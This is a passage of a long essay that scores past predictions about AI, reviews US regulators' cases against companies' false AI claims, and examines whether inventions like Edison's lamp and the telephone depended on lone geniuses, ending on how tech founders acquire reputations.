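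These men were also more optimistic than their colleagues. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they were more than 50 years away.

### Watson

Watson, an IBM system that answered questions in ordinary English, beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in February 2011. Immediately afterwards, IBM announced that it would use Watson in medicine, with the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months. In February 2013, about a week before the 24 months ended, IBM and two partners announced a product to advise doctors on treating lung cancer.

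IBM's Watson didn't do what the publicity had led hospitals to expect. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it in 2016 without using it on patients, according to University of Texas auditors. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. The system had learned largely from patient cases that a few doctors had made up.

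One of Watson's better results came from Bengaluru, where doctors found that it agreed with their own panel of specialists in 93 per cent of breast cancer cases, though that doesn't show that patients did any better. In 2022 IBM sold most of its health data business to an investment firm. IBM's 2011 forecast was accurate because the company had promised only that a product would go on sale.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

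Musk has given many dates for driverless cars. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. He made the robotaxi forecast in 2019. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

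The technology wasn't so far behind Musk's dates. In October 2020, within his deadline, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of Phoenix. Waymo had mapped a small area in detail and fitted its cars with expensive sensors. Musk was promising something much harder, a software update that would let ordinary customers' cars drive themselves nearly anywhere.

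Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He added that AI might take ten years to outperform them, but people who quote him tend to leave that out. By 2021 AI matched specialists on some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular disease in one kind of scan, but radiologists do much more than that. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hong uses Hinton's forecast to argue that predictions matter most when people make them, and that most people have forgotten them by the time they are supposed to come true.

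### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 10 March 2025, without saying whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That same month Google put its own share at nearly half, and most companies were probably well behind Google. So he was wrong about the world's code but, by his own account, roughly right about a few firms that used AI most for coding. Since he runs one of those firms, he may have been generalising from what he saw there.

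### Scoring the doubters

People who doubt AI also have an audience to please, so the same rule should apply to them. In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, Bachman, a mathematics professor, argues that calls to resist AI hype have become a genre of their own, and that he hears them in universities far more often than the hype itself.

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubert Dreyfus, philosopher, 1965 | In paraphrase: the methods of 1960s AI won't lead to general intelligence | None | Right about those methods |
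| Gary Marcus, psychologist, March 2024 | "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | End of 2024 | Right about GPT-5, which came out in August 2025; otherwise arguable |
| Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, October 2024 | "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" | None | Not a forecast, though people used it as one |
| Terence Tao, mathematician, November 2024, on a set of very hard test problems | "resist AIs for several years at least" | About 2027 | Missed; OpenAI reported a model solving a quarter of them a month later |

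Dreyfus's predictions have held up best. Early AI programs followed explicit rules, and he argued in a report for the RAND Corporation that much of human intelligence doesn't work that way. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when his argument covered only computers that followed explicit rules. Neural networks also run on digital computers, and they now do several of the things he called impossible.

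Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have made the most accurate early remark in Muehlhauser's collection. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need machines in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, though he gave no date for such machines.

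In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the usual way of improving language models, training bigger ones on more text, was giving smaller gains. Marcus wrote that the models had "reached a point of diminishing returns". AI companies were already training models to work through problems at length before answering, and progress continued. The narrow claim that the usual method was giving smaller gains holds up fairly well, but the popular claim that AI had stalled was wrong.

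At first, good evidence supported the doubts about AI's ability in mathematics. Mirzadeh and colleagues took school word problems and added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and some models' scores fell by as much as 65 per cent. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after it emerged that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature.

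By the autumn of 2026, the claim that language models can't do original mathematics was no longer defensible. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September and released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all of them are wrong.

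This proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what the Lean community checked over the next day: that the formal statement matches the ordinary one, that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean itself. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community's announcement that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

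The proof also fulfills, or nearly fulfills, the 1957 theorem forecast, about 59 years late. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so an expert and a machine proved the theorem together. Nobody yet understands the whole argument, because Alpöge found that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A doubter can still say that AI needs expert guidance, or that a proof nobody understands is worth less, but those are new claims that need their own dates and tests.

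### Programming: more code, fewer extra releases

Amodei's forecast was about how much of the code AI writes, but most people care more about how much working software gets produced. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured both for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of when each developer started using AI tools to compare those who had started with similar developers who had not.

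They counted commits, which are saved batches of changes to a project. Tools that complete the code a programmer is typing raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents, which write code on request, brought the rise to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reported in September 2026 that releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. The number of new apps grew moderately across four app marketplaces, and app use did not increase.

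Quartz (2026) gives the steps in between for interactive agents. Lines of code rose by 741 per cent, code submitted for review by 65 per cent, and releases by 20 per cent. The article also describes the 140 per cent figure as code submitted for review, which can't be right if that rose by 65 per cent. The paper's own summary describes it as commits. A single figure for "AI productivity" can therefore vary widely depending on what is measured.

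Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, and review, test and approve the code, and those steps limit the whole process. The researchers put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, a low value, which means that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other.

A made-up example shows how strong the limit is. Suppose AI and human effort, A and H, both start at 1 and matter equally. The standard formula with this elasticity gives output as (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by about 24 per cent, and even unlimited A would raise it by only 26 per cent. To get much more, people would have to work through the other steps faster or hand some of them to AI.

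Developers often choose to take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, and matching them with similar developers may not fully correct for that. Randomised trials avoid the problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials with 4,867 developers. Those given an AI completion tool finished 26 per cent more tasks, with a wide margin of error, from roughly 6 to 46 per cent.

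The research group METR ran a much smaller trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that they took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR said in early 2026 that developers were probably faster with AI by that point. But the trial is a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

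So both sides have a point about programming. AI has greatly increased the amount of code, but as of the 2026 study this had led to only modestly more software.

### What a fair test needs

Nobody can score a prediction without a date, but the date can include a margin of error. In 1959 Good estimated that a useful artificial brain was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. By 1990 anyone could see that he was wrong.

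A checkable prediction also needs an outcome that two people who disagree would judge the same way. If someone predicts that AI will write "ninety per cent of the code", people can argue about whose code counts, and whether a line that AI suggested and a person rewrote counts as AI's. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* tried to measure the accuracy of old forecasts covering ten years or more, and found that many were too vague to judge.

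Finally, whoever chooses the predictions has to do so before knowing how they turned out. The fourteen scored above are mostly famous, and forecasts often become famous by failing badly, so they can't show how often AI forecasters are wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website, has the same weakness because it is presented as a catalogue of forecasts that "the calendar has since refuted", though it also includes some that are still open. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), also anonymous, is better designed in one respect, because it follows named forecasters and records what each predicted, but somebody still had to choose the forecasters.

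Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts did no better than other people, and the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. Such collections may not represent forecasters in general, though. Muehlhauser examined a similar one and found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from three small groups, one of them a circle of futurists who mostly knew each other.

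Surveys that ask many people about a fixed list of milestones avoid most of these problems. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates that AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023. They had expected AI to write simple sorting programs around 2026, but it could do so by 2021. They had also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and that hadn't happened. A list of only failed promises would have left out the milestones that AI reached earlier than expected.

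### Puffery and deception

American law also distinguishes claims that people can check from puffery, which is legal praise too vague or too obviously exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2000 a federal appeals court let the pizza chain Papa John's keep its slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." because nobody can measure "better" in that sense.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the decision to buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie. An advertiser also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, which is similar to the evidence test for hype. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices similar statements to investors.

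Both agencies have brought cases over false claims about AI.

| Company | Claim | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | Used AI and clients' own data to pick investments | It didn't have the abilities it claimed | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | The first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
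| DoNotPay, legal services (FTC, 2024) | A "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the product matched a human lawyer | $193,000, and notices to past customers |
| Evolv, security scanners (FTC, 2024) | AI scanners that find weapons and ignore harmless items | The claims went beyond the evidence | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Presto Automation, restaurant software (SEC, 2025) | AI that removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | An order to stop, with no fine |
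| Workado, AI-text detector (FTC, 2025) | 98 per cent accurate | 53 per cent accurate on general text | An order to stop, and notices to customers |

All six companies settled, so no court ruled on any of these claims. The penalties were small, and so were most of the companies. Every case concerned claims about what a product could already do, not forecasts.

Forecasts are much harder to challenge. A 1995 law protects companies from private lawsuits over predictions to investors if the predictions come with meaningful warnings, or if the people suing can't show that the speaker knew they were false. This protection doesn't apply to lawsuits by the SEC. In the 2015 Omnicare case, the Supreme Court also held that even a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. An AI company that gave investors a date for human-level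 AI while hiding contrary test results could be liable under that rule.

The law has treated Tesla's forecasts differently from its product descriptions. When customers sued over self-driving cars that hadn't arrived, Tesla's lawyers argued in 2022 that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholders' suit over the company's self-driving claims, treating many of the statements as forecasts. But California's motor vehicle regulator challenged the name "Autopilot", which described cars already on sale. A judge in that case found the name misleading, the regulator threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, and in early 2026 Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there.

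## Do inventions depend on lone geniuses?

Investors sold gas shares in October 1878 largely because of Edison's reputation. Their reaction fits the genius myth, the belief that an invention is mainly the work of one exceptional person, who therefore deserves unusual credit and authority.

The usual argument against the belief that inventions depend on lone geniuses has three steps. First, most important inventions were each made by several people at about the same time. Second, somebody else would therefore have produced the lamp if Edison had never lived. Third, the public therefore gives him credit and authority that he hasn't earned. Each step needs its own evidence, because a person can accept one and still reject the next.

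### Counting simultaneous inventions

Simultaneous invention happens when two or more people or teams independently make the same invention at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of cases in their 1922 article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Its 148 entries include calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz), natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace) and the telephone. The psychologist Floyd Allport explained Ogburn's reasoning in a 1924 review, *Social Change*. Ogburn argued that human bodies and brains have hardly changed since the last ice age, so biology can't account for the growth of technology. The growth must therefore come from the stock of tools and ideas that people inherit. Once that stock contains the parts of an invention, several people can put them together.

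In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries in science that he had studied with Elinor Barber. In a passage reprinted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Two years later Merton (1963) remarked that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the existence of multiple discoveries, so the idea was itself a multiple discovery.

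Neither list shows that multiple discovery is the normal case, because neither counts the discoveries that only one person made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate that number. In his model, a thousand apples on a tree represent possible discoveries, and a thousand blindfolded people, representing scientists, each grab one at random. The expected number of apples grabbed by exactly *k* people is about 1000 × e⁻¹/*k*!, which can be compared with Merton's cases.

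| Discoverers | Price's model | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Not counted |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good apart from the last rows, probably because some discoveries are easier to make than others. If the model is right, only one person made each of 368 of the 632 discoveries made, or 58 per cent. So Merton's own figures are compatible with most discoveries having a single author.

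Merton replied that scientists often drop a project when they read that somebody else has finished it. Many apparently single discoveries would then have had runners-up who left no trace, though nobody knows how many. What counts as "the same time" is also somewhat loose, since about a third of Merton's cases involved a gap of ten years or more. Critics whose objections appear in *Multiple Discovery* (2026) add that, on close inspection, some cases fit the pattern much better than others.

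The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the idea to 33 famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). Robert Fulton was one of eight people who developed steamboats at roughly the same time. Walter Hunt built a sewing machine about ten years before Elias Howe, whom the Supreme Court later treated as its pioneer. Four men developed the telegraph so close together in time that, in the Court's view, none of them could have copied the others. Lemley thinks this happens because inventors respond to the same demand, use the same newly cheap materials, and work within the same physical laws. The abstract of the version published in the Michigan Law Review in 2012 still described "almost all" of hundreds of significant technologies as invented simultaneously or nearly so. In *Lemley* (2011), a review of the draft on Written Description, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette picked out penicillin and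 the photocopier as Lemley's exceptions.

Lemley also cites his research with Christopher Cotropia, which found that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the product independently rather than copying it. This is good evidence that people often develop the same thing separately, but weaker evidence that they do so at the same time, because a defendant may have developed the product years after the patent.

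### The lamp

Lemley writes that two Americans, William Sawyer and Albon Man, invented and patented the light bulb, and that Edison found a better filament, a particular species of bamboo. In Lemley's account, Edison's real talent was for manufacturing and selling the bulb.

John Howells, who teaches business at Aarhus University in Denmark, and the engineer Ron Katznelson published a harsh rebuttal the same year. They pointed out that Lemley had cited an 1895 Supreme Court case about the lamp without mentioning that Sawyer and Man's side lost.

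| Year | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | Patent Office | Sawyer and Man were ahead of Edison, in a dispute mainly about carbonised paper |
| 1889 | Federal court, Pennsylvania | Sawyer and Man's broad claims are void |
| 1891 | Federal court, New York | Edison's patent is valid and a competitor has infringed it |
| 1892 | Federal appeals court | Edison's patent is valid |
| 1895 | Supreme Court | Sawyer and Man's claims, except the one for paper, are too indefinite |

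Sawyer and Man applied for their patent in January 1880, a month after Edison applied for one on a carbonised-paper lamp. As amended in 1885, their patent claimed every lamp conductor made of carbonised fibrous or textile material. In the Pennsylvania case, *Consolidated Electric Light Co. v. McKeesport Light Co.*, Justice Joseph Bradley rejected this claim because people had used charcoal in lamps for decades. He also thought the patent's owners had rewritten the application to cover Edison's lamps. He found the evidence about Sawyer and Man's own lamps "so contradictory and suspicious" that he could hardly believe it.

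The Supreme Court's reason in *The Incandescent Lamp Patent* was narrower. Edison had searched through more than 6,000 plant materials and found that only about three species of bamboo, a cane from the Amazon and one or two agave fibres worked. So plant fibres had no common quality that suited them to lamps, and Sawyer and Man's patent didn't help anybody find the good ones. The company suing Edison's side admitted that the Sawyer and Man lamp "was never a commercial success".

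Howells and Katznelson are right that Lemley should have reported this. But the 1895 ruling settled how much Sawyer and Man could claim, not whether they had made a lamp. Bradley supposed that Edison had discovered the principle of the modern lamp because Edison held the patent on it, but added, "It may be the discovery of some other person".

The lifetimes of the lamps are also less settled than the rebuttal suggests. Howells and Katznelson say that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted "only a few hours" and that Edison's lasted a hundred times longer. In the Pennsylvania case, witnesses had sworn that the earlier lamps burned for "days or weeks or months", though Bradley doubted them. The hundredfold gap also compares Edison's commercial lamp with his rivals' prototypes. Katznelson's *Thomas Edison and the Consumer Welfare Benefits of Patent Enforcement* (IPWatchdog, 2021) gives more than 1,000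 hours for a thin carbon filament in a near-perfect vacuum, and says that Edison settled on bamboo in 1880. His first promising carbon lamp, in October 1879, glowed for more than forty hours according to Helen Lewis's *The Messy Reality Behind Thomas Edison's 'Genius'*, an extract from her book *The Genius Myth* (2025). Robert Friedel and Paul Israel, who worked through the laboratory notebooks for their history of the lamp, put it at under fifteen.

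The better argument for Edison concerns electrical resistance, because a low-resistance lamp could burn for months and still be useless for lighting a city. According to his patent, earlier carbon lamps had a resistance of one to four ohms, while a carbonised thread had 100 to 500. Higher resistance reduces the amount of copper a lighting company has to buy. A lamp with resistance *R* that uses power *P* draws a current of √(*P*/*R*), and a supply wire with resistance *r* wastes power equal to the current squared times *r*, or *P* × *r*/*R*. If *R* rises from 2 ohms to 100, the same wire wastes a fiftieth as much power, or the company can use a fiftieth of the copper with the same loss.

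St George Lane-Fox, an English inventor, also saw the advantages of a high-resistance lamp, and set them out in two patents of October 1878 and a letter to The Times that December. In *Edison Electric Light Co. v. United States Electric Lighting Co*, an 1891 New York case, Judge William Wallace described Lane-Fox and Edison as the only notable electricians who had seen that such a lamp could work. Neither had one that lasted until Edison made one with a thread of carbon in a bulb of fused glass, and Wallace upheld his patent for it. Howells and Katznelson go too far in writing that nobody was a candidate for simultaneous invention, but they have a strong case about the durable lamp.

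Lemley accuses them of ignoring Edison's rival Joseph Swan, a chemist in Newcastle. Lewis reports that by 1860 Swan had a working bulb with a carbonised-paper filament, which quickly burned out. He returned to the problem when better vacuum pumps appeared, and showed a carbon lamp to audiences in north-east England in the winter of 1878–79, months before Edison's thread lamp. Its burner was a fairly thick, low-resistance rod, though Swan had moved to thin filaments by 1880. Lemley says that Swan sued Edison in England and won, but the usual account is that the two sides merged their British companies in 1883 to avoid a trial, and the joint company then defended Edison's patent.

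### The telephone

Howells and Katznelson did not address the telephone, which is probably Lemley's best example. On 14 February 1876 the Patent Office received an application from Alexander Graham Bell and a caveat from Elisha Gray, an electrical engineer. An inventor could file a caveat for something he was still working on, so that the office would warn him if somebody else applied for a patent on the same thing. Both men described sending speech by varying the strength of an electric current. Bell got his patent on 7 March, three days before he first sent an intelligible sentence.

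Bell's apparatus that day used a wire dipping into liquid, much like the one described in Gray's caveat, and people have suspected ever since that Bell had seen the caveat. Zenas Wilber, the patent examiner, swore in 1886 that he had shown it to Bell, but Bell denied this, and Wilber had earlier sworn otherwise. If Wilber's 1886 statement was true, the telephone is a poor example of simultaneous invention, because Bell was not working independently.

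Others had also come close to inventing the telephone. The German teacher Philipp Reis built a transmitter around 1860, and Bell testified that an apparatus by the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz for making vowel sounds had set him experimenting. When the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888, three of the seven justices thought that Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic who is now almost forgotten, had invented the telephone first. Bradley, who dismissed Sawyer and Man's claims a year later, wrote their dissent and called the evidence "overwhelming".

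However, Gray might not have developed the telephone as Bell did, even though both men had the idea. The historian David Hounshell argues that Gray, an established telegraph engineer, saw little commercial value in a talking telegraph and focused on sending several messages down one wire. Bell taught deaf students and cared about speech.

### What counts as the same invention

Lemley and his critics disagree mostly because they differ in how broadly they describe an invention. Whether the lamp depended on a lone genius has a different answer at each level of description.

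| Description of "the lamp" | Who had it | Simultaneous? |
|---|---|---|
| A conductor that glows inside sealed glass | Several people from the 1840s on, including Swan by 1860 and Sawyer and Man in 1878 | More a sequence, spread over decades |
| The idea of a lamp with high resistance and a small glowing surface | Lane-Fox in October 1878, Edison by the following April | Yes |
| A durable, high-resistance carbon filament in an all-glass vacuum bulb | Edison in late 1879 | No, according to the American courts |

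Howells and Katznelson judge simultaneous invention by a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that state exactly what an inventor owns. In a reply on the patent law site IPWatchdog (2011), they argued that people merely working "along similar lines" to the steam engine pioneer James Watt weren't simultaneous inventors, because a court had upheld his patent against earlier ones. By this standard there are almost no simultaneous inventions, since patent offices try not to grant the same claim twice. In a passage that IPBiz's *More on "myths" surrounding simultaneous independent invention* (2017) reprints, Ouellette objected that Lemley was making a historical point about how much Edison built on other people's ideas, so the wording of Edison's patent didn't matter.

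Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent, and when two applications overlapped, officials held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented first. The critics Howells and Katznelson also treat the small number of interferences as decisive evidence that simultaneous invention is rare. Cohen and Ishii (2006) did find that interferences were rare in general, though highly concentrated among chemical and biomedical firms. But the count covers all patents, most of them for minor improvements, while Lemley wrote about major inventions. It also leaves out inventors who gave up or never applied.

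Some of the critics' complaints are about factual accuracy rather than definitions. They say that a sentence Lemley quoted about Watt doesn't appear on the page he cited or anywhere else in the book, and that his paper implied Alexander Fleming had patent rights over penicillin, which Fleming never patented. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley replied that the critics had examined only four of his 33 inventions and seemed to agree with him about two. They answered that four bad cases out of four made the other 29 untrustworthy. That would be a fair inference if the four were a random sample, but the critics chose them.

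The broad description is more useful for judging whether the world needed Edison, because a householder in 1890 wanted a steady electric light and didn't care how the filament joined the wire.

### When a leading scientist dies

Even if several people were close to an invention, Merton thought the one who finished it may still have mattered. He found that Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that it had taken 30 other scientists to make the same ones. On this view, a genius does what many less gifted people would otherwise have done between them, perhaps more slowly. Merton gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who found the relation between voltage and current in 1781 but never published it. Georg Ohm published the same relation in 1827.

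Economists have used early deaths to estimate how much science depends on particular people. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active with the co-authors of similar scientists who had lived. After a death, the co-authors' rate of publication, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down. The loss depended more on how close a co-author's topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that the dead scientist had been supplying ideas.

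In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. They used an algorithm that finds related medical articles to identify the narrow fields in which each had published, and matched these with the fields of stars who lived. After a scientist's death, collaborators published much less in the field, while papers by everybody else rose by about 8 per cent relative to the matched fields. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

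The result does not fully support either side of the argument. The stars were replaceable in the sense that work in their fields continued without them, and some of it was very good. But the work went in a different direction, so who led a field had affected what it discovered. The researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive. If so, when the public credits a leading figure with his advances, it cannot take into account the ones he discouraged others from attempting.

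Both studies concern established researchers in academic medicine. The early death of an established researcher can't show what would have happened if that person had never entered the field. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) came closer to ordinary invention by using American tax and patent records. Eight years after an inventor died early, surviving co-inventors earned about 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by about 15 per cent. The effect came from close-knit teams, so the survivors had probably lost a working partnership, whether or not the dead inventor was unusually gifted.

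After the courts enforced Edison's patent in 1891 and 1892, his rivals had to make lamps that avoided it. Katznelson and Howells, in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent*, found that patents on non-infringing designs rose from about 3 a year to 17, the number of manufacturers nearly doubled, and the price of a lamp fell from about 60 cents to 20. Westinghouse, Edison's main rival, returned to an older type of bulb with a stopper and used it to light the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The rivals could plainly manage without Edison's exact design, but they had all read his patent by then, so their success is weak evidence of how long they would have taken to find the principle.

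### How inventors became heroes

The historian Christine MacLeod traces how the British came to credit inventions to individual heroes in *Heroes of Invention* (2007). In the eighteenth century people tended to class inventors with "projectors", the promoters of dubious schemes. James Watt's fame changed that, mostly after his death in 1819. In 1824 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, chaired a meeting to raise money for a monument, and the organisers later put a colossal statue of Watt in Westminster Abbey. MacLeod interprets the campaign as political. Manufacturers and reformers wanted a peaceful hero to set beside the generals and admirals, and Watt's fame helped them claim some of the credit for Britain's power and more political influence.

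Patents gave people another reason to argue about heroic inventors. In the middle of the nineteenth century, free traders tried to abolish the British patent system, arguing that several people usually hit on an invention at the same time, so it was unfair to reward only one of them. Defenders of patents pointed to the great inventors. Lemley and his critics were continuing an argument older than Ogburn's list, and in both debates the history of invention mattered to people who had a position on patents.

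American patent law also favoured single names. Lemley points out that the United States issued patents to individuals, not companies, which suited a laboratory run by one famous man. Lewis writes that Charles Batchelor made the promising thread lamp of October 1879, but the patent is in Edison's name. She argues that Edison's investors wanted him to take the credit because they had patents to protect and knew his name was valuable. Journalists had their own reasons to promote him. Edwin Fox of the New York Herald, who flattered Edison in print, received eight shares in his electric light company in January 1879.

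Biographers and children's authors kept the story going after Edison had stopped producing much. The historian Wyn Wachhorst, cited by Lewis, found that since the Second World War a growing share of books about Edison has been written for children, and for younger children. In 1932, a former assistant's article in Harper's portrayed him spitting on the floor and declaring in dialect that there were no rules. In the same decade, his former secretary invoked his name against the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of public works and welfare, calling it a threat to individual initiative.

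Lewis calls Edison "a selfish genius" and considers the metered power grid his most underrated innovation. She complains that the legend of the solitary inventor hid what he was best at, which was running a laboratory and fitting complicated systems together. Newspapers still print similar stories about technology founders, whose companies usually employ many more people than Menlo Park did.

### Which step survives

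The historical claim holds up best. Several people were close to most of the famous inventions in Lemley's paper, if "the invention" means something a customer would recognise, such as an electric light for the house. The claim doesn't hold for exact designs. Nobody has shown that it holds for "almost all" inventions either, because the lists leave out inventions that only one person was close to.

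The claim that any inventor was replaceable is true only if we allow for a delay and a somewhat different result. Going by the dates above, Swan or Lane-Fox would probably have had a practical lamp within a few years of Edison. The telephone might have taken longer to reach ordinary homes if Gray had kept thinking of it as a sideline. Both delays would have been much shorter than the 46 years between Cavendish and Ohm.

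Neither of these shows that the credit is unearned. Edison found a filament that worked and built a system around it before anyone else did. People can reasonably honour him for being early, though they have much less reason to credit him with the whole light bulb. Nothing in this history supports the authority that came with the credit. Lewis reports that, as an old man, Edison regularly made headlines with his views on women, Turks and whether people have souls.

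## How technology founders come to be seen as geniuses

People still give technology founders the kind of authority Edison had in old age. Helen Lewis, whose book traces the idea of genius, calls today's version "the tech superman", a start-up founder credited with an insight nobody else has. In the Irish Times interview *Maybe Elon Musk is quite gullible*, she accepts that some people achieve extraordinary things. She objects to the step from "I've done something extraordinary" to "I'm an extraordinary person", because the second implies that whatever the person does next will be brilliant too. She also says nobody can be a genius alone, because other people have to give them the title.

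### How founders build a reputation

Founders need a reputation early because they have to persuade people to believe in a product before it exists, as Lewis points out in Penguin's *Helen Lewis on The Genius Myth*. The investor Peter Thiel treats this persuasion as part of the job. In On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the journalist Om Malik summarises Thiel's view of the founding story, which is that people have to believe something untrue so that it can become true.

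A biography written with the founder's help can spread the idea that the founder is a genius. Steve Jobs asked Walter Isaacson to write his life, and Musk let Isaacson follow him for about two years. Writers who depend on access can repeat their subject's mistakes. In his 2023 book, Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off his satellite internet service near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack. Isaacson later said he had misunderstood his conversations with Musk, and that the service had never been on there.

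A product launch lets founders present themselves as genius inventors in person. When Jobs presented the iPhone in January 2007, the phone crashed so often that he followed a sequence of tasks engineers had found it could usually complete. It worked by the time it went on sale that June. Edison had similarly ushered reporters out before his bulb failed.

Magazine profiles of founders add what looks like an outsider's judgment, while personal essays let founders address readers without an interviewer. In the autumn of 2024, Altman and Amodei each published an essay about the future of civilisation on his own website.

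In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) compares the stories in which founders cast themselves as visionaries to the origin myths of the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, which the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski studied during the First World War. Those myths told where ancestors had come out of the ground, and this justified their descendants' claims to the land. Schmer-Galunder argues that founders likewise use their stories to justify their authority. The comparison is suggestive, but she offers no evidence about how many people accept that justification.

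### What a reputation buys

A founder's reputation can bring in money quickly. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, toured the offices of the desk-rental company WeWork for about twelve minutes in 2016 and soon agreed with its founder, Adam Neumann, to invest $4.4 billion. WeWork abandoned its first attempt to go public in 2019, after investors read its accounts, and went bankrupt in 2023. By then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put about $350 million into Neumann's next company.

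Admired founders can keep control after selling most of the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. This gives him about 61 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders can't remove him.

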